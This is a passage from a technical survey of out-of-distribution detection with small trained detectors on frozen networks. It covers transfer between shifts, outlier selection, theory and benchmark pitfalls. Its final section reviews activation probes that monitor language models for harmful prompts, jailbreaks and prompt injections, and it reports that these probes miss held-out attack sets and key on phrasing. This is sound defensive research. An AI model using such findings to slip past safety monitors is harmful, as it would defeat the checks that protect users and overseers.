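AUROC = Φ(‖δ‖ cos θ / √2)

The cosine is 1 if the two shifts point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table uses an invented far shift of length 20 and a near shift of length 3.

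| Cosine with the learned direction | AUROC on the far shift | AUROC on the near shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 66% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 0.2% | 34% |

When the cosine between the two shifts is 0.2, a detector trained on the near shift catches the far one almost perfectly, but a detector trained on the far shift does poorly on the near one. The angle is the same in both cases, but a large shift can change the detector's score a lot even when it is mostly in other directions. For this reason, Dong and colleagues probably tested the easier direction when they went from CIFAR-100 to house numbers and textures.

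A far shift can be small in every channel. A shift of length 20, spread evenly over 8,000 channels, moves each one by only 0.22 standard deviations. But a detector trained on one shift catches another well only if the two shifts point in partly similar directions. Two random directions in 8,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, and at a cosine of 0.01 even the far shift gives an AUROC of only about 56%. High transfer scores therefore suggest that different OOD datasets shift some of the same channels in the same direction.

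When the cosine is negative, greater length makes the result worse, because the detector scores the OOD inputs as more normal. The BIM result fits this pattern. In the formula, the AUROC of 96.8% after training directly on BIM implies a length of about 2.6. The AUROC of 3.1% after training on FGSM then implies a cosine of about −1, which means the two attacks shifted those two statistics in almost exactly opposite directions.

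### Four shifts, tested in both directions

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) tested both directions directly in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They trained a small perceptron on features from the sixth block of a frozen Vision Transformer, with ImageNet as ID. Their shifts keep ImageNet's classes but change how the pictures look, whereas going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 changes the classes. The shifts they count as near are ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and GenImage, which has AI-generated pictures of the same classes. The far shifts are ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sketches and other renderings, and ImageNet-C, here meaning the corruption benchmark, which has 15 kinds of noise, blur and similar damage.

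The perceptron learned from known normal images and an unlabelled pool, half of which was shifted, with no true OOD labels. The method first labels the pool images closest to the normal ones as normal and the most distant as shifted, then spreads these labels to their neighbours. Trained on these labels, the perceptron reached an average AUROC of 97.9% on the near shifts and 98.5% on the far ones when training and test used the same shift. Its results on unseen shifts were much lower.

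| Trained on | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (near) | – | 91.0% | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| GenImage (near) | 89.7% | – | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet-R (far) | 79.2% | 87.3% | – | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-C (far) | 62.8% | 56.8% | 71.2% | – |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, no training on shifts | 58.3% | 59.5% | 86.0% | 75.0% |

The cells average 76% from near to far and 72% from far to near, a much smaller difference than in the invented example. The choice of shifts mattered more than the direction. Detectors trained on one near shift scored about 90% on the other, compared with about 70% between the two far shifts. Training on corrupted photographs transferred worst to the other shifts, even though it covered 15 kinds of damage.

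The angle formula suggests why the direction made little difference. Solving it for length using the same-shift averages gives about 2.9 for the near shifts and 3.1 for the far ones, so they were almost equally long in the features this detector used. A shift that looks small to a person can be about as long in a network's features as one that looks large.

A cosine for each pair of shifts can also be estimated from the transfer scores. It is about 0.6 to 0.7 between ImageNet-V2 and GenImage in either direction, about 0.4 between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for every pairing with ImageNet-C. These estimates are rough because a perceptron is not linear and the same-shift scores are averages over two datasets, but most are nearly the same in both directions, as a true cosine must be.

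The bottom row shows that on the two far shifts, the plain nearest-neighbour distance beat every detector trained on a different shift. On the near shifts, the trained detectors did better in five of six cases, often by 20 points or more. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of layer, since Gabetni and colleagues picked the sixth block for how well it separated these kinds of shift. Even so, labels from the wrong shift can be useful where an untrained distance performs close to chance.

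One entry in their results must be wrong. For the detector trained on ImageNet-V2 and tested on GenImage, they report an AUROC of 91.0% and an FPR95 of 0.36%, but an FPR95 that low implies an AUROC of at least 94.7%. If the AUROC is wrong, detectors transfer between the two near shifts even better than reported.

### Features that help with one OOD set only

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that poor transfer results from the features ordinary classifiers learn. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from both. In a small example, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

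They then looked for the best possible result from fixed features. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images of the same kinds. The classifier still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. With features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network they tried, it misranked more than 5% of pairs of one ID and one OOD image.

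A linear classifier on the final features is not enough to support Li and colleagues' claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses the features. A perceptron could find a curved boundary, and NMD also uses the earlier layers, which may keep information that the last one has dropped. The result for the self-supervised ResNet-34 supports the weaker claim that the network's training matters. It learned without class labels, so it was less likely to discard details irrelevant to the ten classes, and it had the best or joint best transfer score on every dataset Dong and colleagues tested.

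Li and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to transfer. They kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 feature directions along which the combined ID and OOD images varied most, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, so most directions were adding noise. But the useful directions differed between OOD sets. On a small Vision Transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but made it considerably worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

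A learned detector has the same problem, since its weights determine how much each direction affects its score. If the training outliers didn't differ along some direction, the detector may give that direction almost no weight, and it will then miss later shifts along it. Li and colleagues selected directions for a distance score and did not transfer a trained detector, so their experiment shows how this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

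### Choosing outliers when the whole network trains

Most of the evidence about which outliers make the best training examples comes from networks whose weights all change during training. These networks can learn new features from the outliers, so the results are only indirect evidence about small detectors.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in favour of near outliers in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With CIFAR-100 as ID, they compared SVHN, CIFAR-10 and images from a generator as outlier sets. They trained each network to classify CIFAR-100 normally and to give equal confidence to every class on the outliers. They rewarded the generator for images that looked like CIFAR-100 but made a group of classifiers disagree about the class. On ImageNet, the same procedure produced patches of familiar objects in an odd order, somewhat like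 Dong and colleagues' shuffled blocks. They tested the networks on Tiny ImageNet, which none had seen as outliers.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50, AUROC | Wide-ResNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| SVHN (far) | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

The generated images did best on both networks. CIFAR-10 clearly beat SVHN only on ResNet-50, and on Wide-ResNet the difference was 0.2 points. Tiny ImageNet also consists of everyday photographs, so it may have more in common with CIFAR-10 than with SVHN's house numbers. But the generated images also helped most on SVHN, which counts against that explanation. They raised the ResNet-50's AUROC on SVHN from 81.0% to 87.0%, while CIFAR-10 outliers raised it to 83.0%. Training on SVHN outliers raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only one point.

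Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that training on near outliers can also seriously harm detection. They compared networks trained only on normal data with versions that also learned from one class of labelled anomalies. They set each network's threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate, then measured the share of anomalies it caught in each class.

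When pictures of tops were the normal class and shirts were the training anomalies, the second network caught far more pullovers, which resemble shirts, than the first. It did about the same or significantly worse on classes unlike shirts, such as boots. The effect was stronger in a set of radio-spectrum measurements. Training on one kind of misuse that resembled normal use raised the share caught from almost zero to over 93% for both that kind and a similar one, but lowered it by more than 50% for two dissimilar kinds.

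Training on anomalies unlike the normal class was safer. When Ye and colleagues trained the network on sneakers instead of shirts, it caught at least 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results on the other classes hardly changed. Training on shirts and sneakers together improved results on most classes but still made the network worse at catching trousers. Ye and colleagues saw similar trends in three datasets and six kinds of model.

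Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to the normal data changes the scoring function more, which would explain both the gains and the losses. An easy outlier such as a sneaker already scores as unusual, so the network can learn it without changing much else.

The two studies also differ in how varied their outliers were. Ye and colleagues' damaging outliers came from a single class, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR-10's ten classes or a broad set of generated images. Near outliers therefore seem useful when they are varied, but risky when they all come from one narrow source. Liznerski and colleagues' experiments with a single outlier fit this reading, since the worst choices often shared the normal class's colours.

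The angle model gives an idea of what variety could add. Suppose that every pair of shifts has a cosine of 0.2 and that a linear detector learns the average direction of k equally long training shifts. Its cosine with a new shift is then

cos θ = 0.2 × √k / √(1 + 0.2 × (k − 1))

The value is 0.2 with one training shift and 0.33 with five, and it can never exceed 0.45. For a near shift of length 3, the AUROC rises from 66% with one training shift to 76% with five, and approaches 83% as the number grows. Training on varied shifts helps because the peculiarities of individual shifts cancel out and leave what they share, but the detector still can't learn what is unique to the new shift.

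Li and colleagues also found that detection depended on how closely new inputs resembled the OOD training examples. They trained a ResNet-18 with an extra output for OOD inputs, using keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution classes and cups and skyscrapers as the OOD examples. The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

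In a separate test, a CIFAR-10 network was trained with photographs from several hundred other categories as outliers. This improved detection for most new kinds of object but not for handwritten digits. It also lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than ten points, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of pictures. A small detector on a frozen network avoids this loss of accuracy.

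### What learning theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm can be sure of learning the task from labelled ID data alone. They call OOD detection learnable, as measured by AUROC, if some algorithm satisfies the following condition for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration:

average of (best achievable AUROC − algorithm's AUROC) ≤ ε(n)

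Here n is the number of ID examples, the average is over random training sets, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The best achievable AUROC is the highest within the chosen family of detectors, such as those a particular network can represent. The word "every" is important because one algorithm must handle all the OOD distributions without knowing which one will occur.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the collection includes every possible pair of distributions. The problem arises when ID and OOD data overlap. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector uses a single statistic. ID inputs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs vary by the same amount around either 0.5 or −0.5. If the detector can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low, the right choice gives an AUROC of 64% and the wrong one 36%. The ID data are identical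 in both cases, so no amount of ID data can show which ranking is right. One OOD example gives some evidence, but only for that shift, and a detector that ranks inputs correctly for one shift will rank them wrongly for the opposite one.

OOD detection is not always learnable, even when the ID and OOD data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, it is learnable in this case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits. The theorem therefore guarantees that detection can be learned with enough training data, but not that a realistic training set is large enough.

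They also found that OOD detection for images is learnable when the OOD data are far-OOD, which agrees with the high scores that many methods reach on house numbers and textures. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the impossible cases become possible under non-uniform learning, a weaker definition that lets the required sample size vary between cases. Uniform learning requires one sample size that is enough for every case.

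Neither set of theorems covers a detector trained on one OOD dataset and tested on another, so they cannot predict how well NMD will transfer. Fang and colleagues do conclude that we should not expect a universal detection algorithm, and that different situations need different algorithms. Experiments also suggest this. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that a method that is stable and effective on near-OOD data may become unreliable on other shifts, and vice versa. When near-OOD data was excluded, a third of the variation in AUROC came from particular pairings of network and method, so a detector that transfers well on one network needs to be tested again on another.

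## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Many of the highest scores for small detectors come from tests in which the OOD training examples and the OOD test images belong to the same dataset. These scores measure how well a detector recognises the kind of OOD input it was trained on, not whether it would notice a new kind. Examples are NMD's 99.9% on cropped LSUN under full access, the 99.9% that its earlier version reached on adversarial images, and the 98.70% that Fort and colleagues reached with ten CIFAR-10 images. NMD's transfer scores and its scores after training on shuffled pictures come from tests in which the OOD training and test images have different sources. Gabetni and colleagues' transfer tests showed that scores from the two kinds of test can differ greatly.

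Same-source scores are still the right ones for some users. If a factory's camera lens fogs up every winter, the next unfamiliar image will probably be a fogged one, so the factory's engineers need to know how well a detector finds fogged images. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue that OOD detection in general is too broad a problem, and that researchers should study narrower settings, including ones where some OOD examples are available.

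### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test that separates recognising familiar outliers from detecting new ones. One dataset supplies the ID images. Another supplies the outliers for training the detector or choosing its settings, including the threshold. The outliers in the final test come from a third dataset, new to the detector. They rotated the datasets through these roles, using six of them as ID data, from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs. This gave 308 combinations for each method, compared with 46 pairs in an ordinary two-dataset test.

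The test used an equal mix of ID and OOD images, so guessing scores 50%. The fully trained detector was an entire image network, VGG-16 or ResNet-50, trained to separate ID images from the training outliers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on images from those two datasets, but 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. If it still accepted almost every ID image, 68% accuracy means it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

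ODIN learns much less from the outliers, which it uses only to set a threshold and two other numbers. It did best on the larger and more varied images, but even there its average accuracy was below 80%.

These accuracy figures are not comparable with the AUROCs in earlier sections, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. A detector can rank inputs well and still have low accuracy if its threshold was chosen for one kind of outlier and doesn't suit another.

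Shafaei and colleagues found that two-dataset tests most overstated the performance of methods with the most freedom to fit the training outliers. If that pattern holds, such tests should overstate the performance of a logistic regression on channel means less than that of a whole ResNet-50, and NMD's transfer scores are consistent with this. The most similar detector to the logistic regression that Shafaei and colleagues tested was a support vector machine, here a small classifier that takes the network's raw class scores as input. It did better than two standard ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, one of which needs five separately trained networks.

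### Rankings that change with the data and the seed

Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairings of ID and OOD datasets, using a ResNet-34 and no OOD examples. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from one late layer, beat ODIN on 12 of the 16. When they cut the ID training data to a tenth, it beat ODIN on only 3, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. When both methods could use OOD examples to choose their settings, the counts were 11 with the full ID data and 6 with a tenth of it, so which method did better still depended on the amount of ID data.

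Two invented datasets, each with two features, show why no ranking of detection scores can hold on every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between the ID classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so top confidence gets an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the class boundary and to a few stray ID points, so top confidence gets 100% and distance gets 32.5%.

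Detector rankings can change even when the data stay the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Its classification accuracy varied little (standard deviation 0.27 points). The table shows four detectors' average AUROCs and the gap between the best and worst seeds for each.

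| Detector | CIFAR-100, average | Gap | SVHN, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 64.3% | 24.1 | 76.8% | 50.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.9% | 21.5 | 78.3% | 23.0 |
| Energy score | 87.8% | 1.3 | 84.3% | 4.8 |
| Top confidence | 85.9% | 1.3 | 85.8% | 3.3 |

On SVHN, the nearest-neighbour detector could come first or last among seven methods, depending on the seed. The ranking also depended on the measure. Top confidence had the best average AUROC on SVHN, but Szyc and colleagues found that a detector based on local density had a better TNR95, at 37.7% compared with 25.5%.

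They suggest that a classifier only has to get the boundaries between classes right, whereas distance methods depend on the whole layout of the features. That layout is hard to estimate with about 2,000 features and 5,000 images per class. Their test on text fits this explanation less well. They trained BERT, a language network, to sort news into three topics and used technology news as the OOD data. Over eight seeds, top confidence varied by 35.7 points and the Mahalanobis distance by only 8.3.

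The AUROC also depends on which version of a classifier is tested. Three public versions of ResNet, all roughly 93% to 94% accurate, gave AUROCs between 70.1% and 89.0% on SVHN when each input was scored by its highest raw class score. Drawing a different set of 10,000 OOD test images changed the AUROC by at most 1.5 points, so a larger test set would do little to make the results more reliable.

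By comparison, the leads on published benchmarks are small. Szyc and colleagues list the best and second-best methods in eight categories of the 2022 version of *OpenOOD*, and the two differ by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The nearest-neighbour scores on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between seeds. If two detectors varied this much and each was tested on its own networks, each would need about 470 training runs for a one-point lead to be twice its standard error. Variation between seeds might also explain part of the 14-point gap between two runs of Haroush and colleagues' method.

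None of the seven methods trains on OOD examples. A learned detector fits new weights for each frozen network, which might compensate for some of the variation. But it also uses internal features, which caused most of the instability in the image tests.

There is some evidence that published rankings carry over to other data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models which did well on their generated images also did well on the standard datasets, and vice versa. But this evidence mostly concerns which networks are more robust, whereas Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on the same type of network. Mukhoti and colleagues also consider the most popular pairs of datasets saturated, since the best AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is already above 99.5%.

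### Resizing, cropping and mislabelled outliers

A detector can also score well by noticing how someone prepared the images. *CSI* (2020), a paper on detecting novel images, reports that the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet pictures in common use contain artificial noise from faulty image operations. It proposes a check that needs no neural network, which is to add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

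TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pixels i and j

Noisy images have a high total. If this total alone separates the out-of-distribution set from the in-distribution set, a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector recognises what is in the pictures.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) measures how much the choice of resizing method affects detection scores. It tests detectors on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 10,000 LSUN images shrunk in four ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps single pixels and discards those between them, which leaves jagged edges. The other three methods blend neighbouring pixels.

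| Resizing method | Gram matrices, AUROC | Gram matrices, TNR95 | Top confidence, AUROC | Top confidence, TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 58.5% |
| Bilinear | 90.7% | 53.8% | 91.6% | 52.2% |
| Bicubic | 90.6% | 51.0% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Lanczos | 91.3% | 53.7% | 92.4% | 54.7% |

Gram matrices scored far better than top confidence on jagged images, but on smoother ones their AUROC was slightly lower and their TNR95 about the same. The Gram method uses every layer, including the early ones, so it was probably detecting the jagged edges. A regression on channel means could do the same, and training it on jagged images would put large weights on the channels that respond to those edges. Scores on shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet, including several in earlier sections, may therefore be too high.

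Dong and colleagues mostly used the cropped version of LSUN, which avoids this damage but may differ from CIFAR in another superficial way. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels from a much larger photograph often shows only a piece of wall or sky, while a CIFAR image usually shows a whole object. A detector could learn to flag plain, smooth pictures without learning anything about scenes.

Mislabelled test images distort scores in the other direction. *In or Out?* reports that in some OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. If half of the supposed outliers were indistinguishable from ID images, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 75%, because it would rank the real outliers correctly but do no better than chance on the rest. A detector that only recognised the style of the OOD collection could score higher.

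### Outliers the network already knows

Most large networks now start from pre-training on a huge collection of images, which may include the very things a test treats as unfamiliar. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, studied this with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They froze each network, trained a new final layer to classify CIFAR-10, and used top confidence to detect outliers. The familiar outliers were held-out photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, minus those that overlapped with CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-50:

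| Pre-training | Unfamiliar: CIFAR-100 | Familiar: ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| BYOL, without labels | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| SwAV, without labels | 85.0% | 81.1% |
| MoCo v2, without labels | 84.8% | 69.4% |

The networks scored similarly on CIFAR-100 but up to 26 points apart on the familiar images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the MoCo network did no better than chance on the familiar images, scoring 49.2%. Miyai and colleagues explain that pre-training with labels pulls images of the same class into a tight group, which tends to lie away from the ID classes. Without labels, the images stay scattered, and some lie among the ID classes.

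This affects how many labelled examples a detector needs. If pre-training has already grouped the images of each OOD class together, a small detector can learn where the group is from a few labelled images. The labelled photographs used to pre-train Fort and colleagues' network probably included most of the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so their ten-image result may depend on the outliers being familiar to the network. Their bacterial classes, which researchers discovered later, needed far more examples. But Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network. Miyai and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap on familiar images to about four points, and they think fine-tuning erases part of what the network had learned about those images.

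Miyai and colleagues recommend measuring distances directly in the pre-trained features, because a nearest-neighbour distance detected the familiar ImageNet photographs almost perfectly with every network. This result may be partly another resizing artefact. Enlarging the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels a side made them blurry, while the ImageNet photographs were sharp. When the OOD data were CIFAR-100 images, enlarged in the same way as the ID images, the nearest-neighbour AUROC was only 77% to 84%.

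### Outlier training on a cleaner benchmark

The benchmark from *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* removes resizing artefacts and counts an image as in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the ID classes, whichever dataset it came from. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* uses this benchmark to compare networks trained with and without outliers. The table gives average AUROCs for ResNet-18.

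| Method | Trained with outliers? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | no | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| Anchored network | no | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 88.9% | 78.5% |
| UDG, the benchmark's own method | yes | 93.8% | 79.6% |

Outlier training helped on CIFAR-10, where UDG had the highest score, but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. The training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test collections, so part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from recognising that collection. The comparison dates from 2022 and covers networks in which outlier training updated all the weights, so it is poor evidence of where a small detector on a frozen network would rank in 2026.

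### What would a convincing test contain?

A test of a small detector should hold out whole shift types, not just individual images. With eight shift types, researchers could train on each one in turn and test on the other seven, which gives 56 pairings. They should also repeat the random draw of ten or 25 training outliers and report the worst result along with the average, since Liznerski and colleagues showed that one bad outlier can push a detector far below chance. Ten draws per training shift on each of five frozen networks with different seeds would give 2,800 scores. Most of the compute would go into training the five networks, because researchers can store the activations once and fitting a logistic regression to a few dozen examples is quick.

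Each trained detector also needs a baseline that averages the same channels of the same network, each scaled by its normal variation. Comparing the two within each network removes much of the noise between seeds, because differences between networks affect both scores. It also isolates what the OOD examples contribute, which a comparison between NMD and Gram matrices cannot do. If the trained detector does better than the baseline only on the shift it trained on, it has learned little beyond recognising that shift.

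The ID and OOD images should start at similar sizes and go through the same resizing steps. The neighbouring-pixel check can then show whether an obvious difference remains. Someone who expects a known shift to recur can still train and test on it, but should collect the training and test examples on different days or with different equipment, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising one batch of pictures.

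Simple artificial images make a useful last check. *In or Out?* provides 17 kinds, with 400 images of each, and suggests that a detector fails on a kind if it misses more than 10% of that kind's images. Some detectors catch most single-colour images but miss completely black ones, which a camera could produce if something covered its lens.

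## Do small detectors work on the activations of language models?

Small detectors on language models reach AUROCs above 99% when the training and test prompts come from the same collections. In a test of four language models, the AUROC falls to between 83% and 92% when whole collections are held out of training. Researchers in this area usually call the detectors "probes", but most are the same logistic regressions and small perceptrons on a frozen network.

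### One list of numbers for every token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token by a list of activations. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token, so a 200-token prompt produces 819,200 activations in that layer. Prompts also vary in length, so a probe must have a rule, called pooling, for turning any number of tokens into one score.

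The simplest rule uses only the last token, whose activations can carry information from all the tokens before it. Another rule scores every token with the same weights w and takes the mean, much as NMD averages a channel over its grid:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and n is the number of tokens. A third rule takes the highest token score instead of the mean. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, that controls how much each token counts:

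score = Σ αⱼ (w·xⱼ), with αⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xᵢ)

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Attention, the mean, and an average weighted by the token scores did best, while the last token consistently did poorly. The attention probe needed a minimum amount of training data to do well. The mean was strongest on small training sets, which makes it a sensible first choice when examples are scarce.

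A detector can overfit a wide layer's activations as easily as it can overfit NMD's long lists. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), for example, fits a logistic regression to about 450 prompts with more than 3,000 activations each, and scores it only on held-out prompts.

Small detectors take very little computation to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe using all 46 layers of a network, with 4,096 activations per layer, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model acting as the monitor would need billions.

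### Harmful or unfamiliar?

The strict definition of OOD compares an input with the network's training data, which makes it hard to apply to a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The training text probably included a lot about weapons and fraud, so a request for help with either may not be OOD by this definition.

Many papers therefore replace the training data with a reference set of acceptable prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026), for example, fits a detector to safe prompts alone and treats toxic content, adversarial prompts and off-topic queries as OOD. "In-distribution" then means "like the reference set", which someone has to choose.

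An input that is unfamiliar under this definition may be harmless, such as a question about bread in a language missing from the reference set. A harmful request can also be worded so much like an ordinary one that its activations lie close to the reference set. Distance from safe prompts measures only unfamiliarity. A probe trained on harmful examples is closer to a harm classifier, though it may learn something else those examples have in common.

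### Ten harmful prompts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran an early test of both approaches on two collections of prompts. Paid workers wrote the first collection while asking a language model for help with ordinary tasks, and the second while trying to provoke harmful responses. The first collection was the reference set, and the detector had to pick out prompts from the second.

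Without harmful examples, Bai and colleagues used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the distance twice, once with the full covariance matrix Σ and once with a matrix D that keeps only each activation's own variance, and subtracted:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x − μ)

The score is large when activations depart from their usual correlations. In an invented example, two activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 1 above their means, the score is 1.05 − 2 = −0.95. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the score is 20 − 2 = 18, although each activation is just as far from its mean. This variant beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size tested. Its best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of the largest model (52 billion parameters).

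They then drew ten harmful prompts at random and trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations. Like Fort and colleagues with their ten images, they repeated the ten examples until there were as many harmful prompts as ordinary ones. On the largest model, which has 64 layers, a classifier on a middle layer reached an AUROC of 94%, with a standard deviation of 2 points over five random draws of the ten prompts. On a four-layer model with 13 million parameters, a classifier on the last layer reached 86%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten examples therefore improved detection about as much as making the model 4,000 times larger.

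Part of the improvement may come from using a trained classifier instead of a distance, as in Fort and colleagues' test. The training and test examples also came from the same collection, written by workers following the same instructions. The classifier may have learned to recognise how people write when paid to provoke a chatbot, which would help less with harmful prompts from other sources.

### Collections left out of training

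Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on harmful prompts from outside their training datasets. They trained each probe, a support vector machine, on the last token's activations in the last layer, using one set of ordinary instructions and one set of harmful questions. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven language models. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5%.

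To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmful prompts harmless but kept their sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts, but only between 0% and 17% when Wang and colleagues also changed the phrasing. The probes evidently relied heavily on phrasing. This isn't surprising, because they were trained on only one harmful set, and its typical phrasing was as good a clue as its content.

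*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used far more varied training data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other documents that a model processes). Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained a logistic regression on the other datasets, using the activations at the last user token. The table compares the AUROC on held-out datasets with the AUROC from the usual test, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

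| Language model | Same datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. On Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none of InjecAgent. A perceptron generalised no better than the regression on Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 84.1%, and its average accuracy was slightly lower than the regression's.

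Related datasets in the training data can also make a probe seem to generalise better than it does. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests, when HarmBench was still in the training data. When Fomin held out both, the share caught across the two sets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the prompt injection datasets, made almost no further difference, perhaps because the datasets in those groups have less in common.

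Wang and colleagues and Fomin both used a fixed threshold, so a probe that caught few malicious prompts may still have ranked them above most harmless ones. The same caveat applies to Shafaei and colleagues' accuracy figures. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ranked each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against a single pool of harmless ones. On HarmBench, a similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 81%, much better than a catch rate of 42.8% would suggest. Much of the failure on a new dataset may come from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to correct than a badly learned direction.

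David and Fomin also improved the ranking by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asks the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and they took the activations at the end of it. The system then discards the instruction, so the response the user receives doesn't change. The AUROC, averaged over nine held-out datasets, rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where it was already high.

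Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much. On Gemma, the instruction seems to have made the directions that separate malicious from harmless prompts more similar across datasets. A probe's AUROC on a source left out of training rose from 74% to 93%, as expected from the geometry of transfer when shifts point in more similar directions.

### From synthetic prompts to real ones

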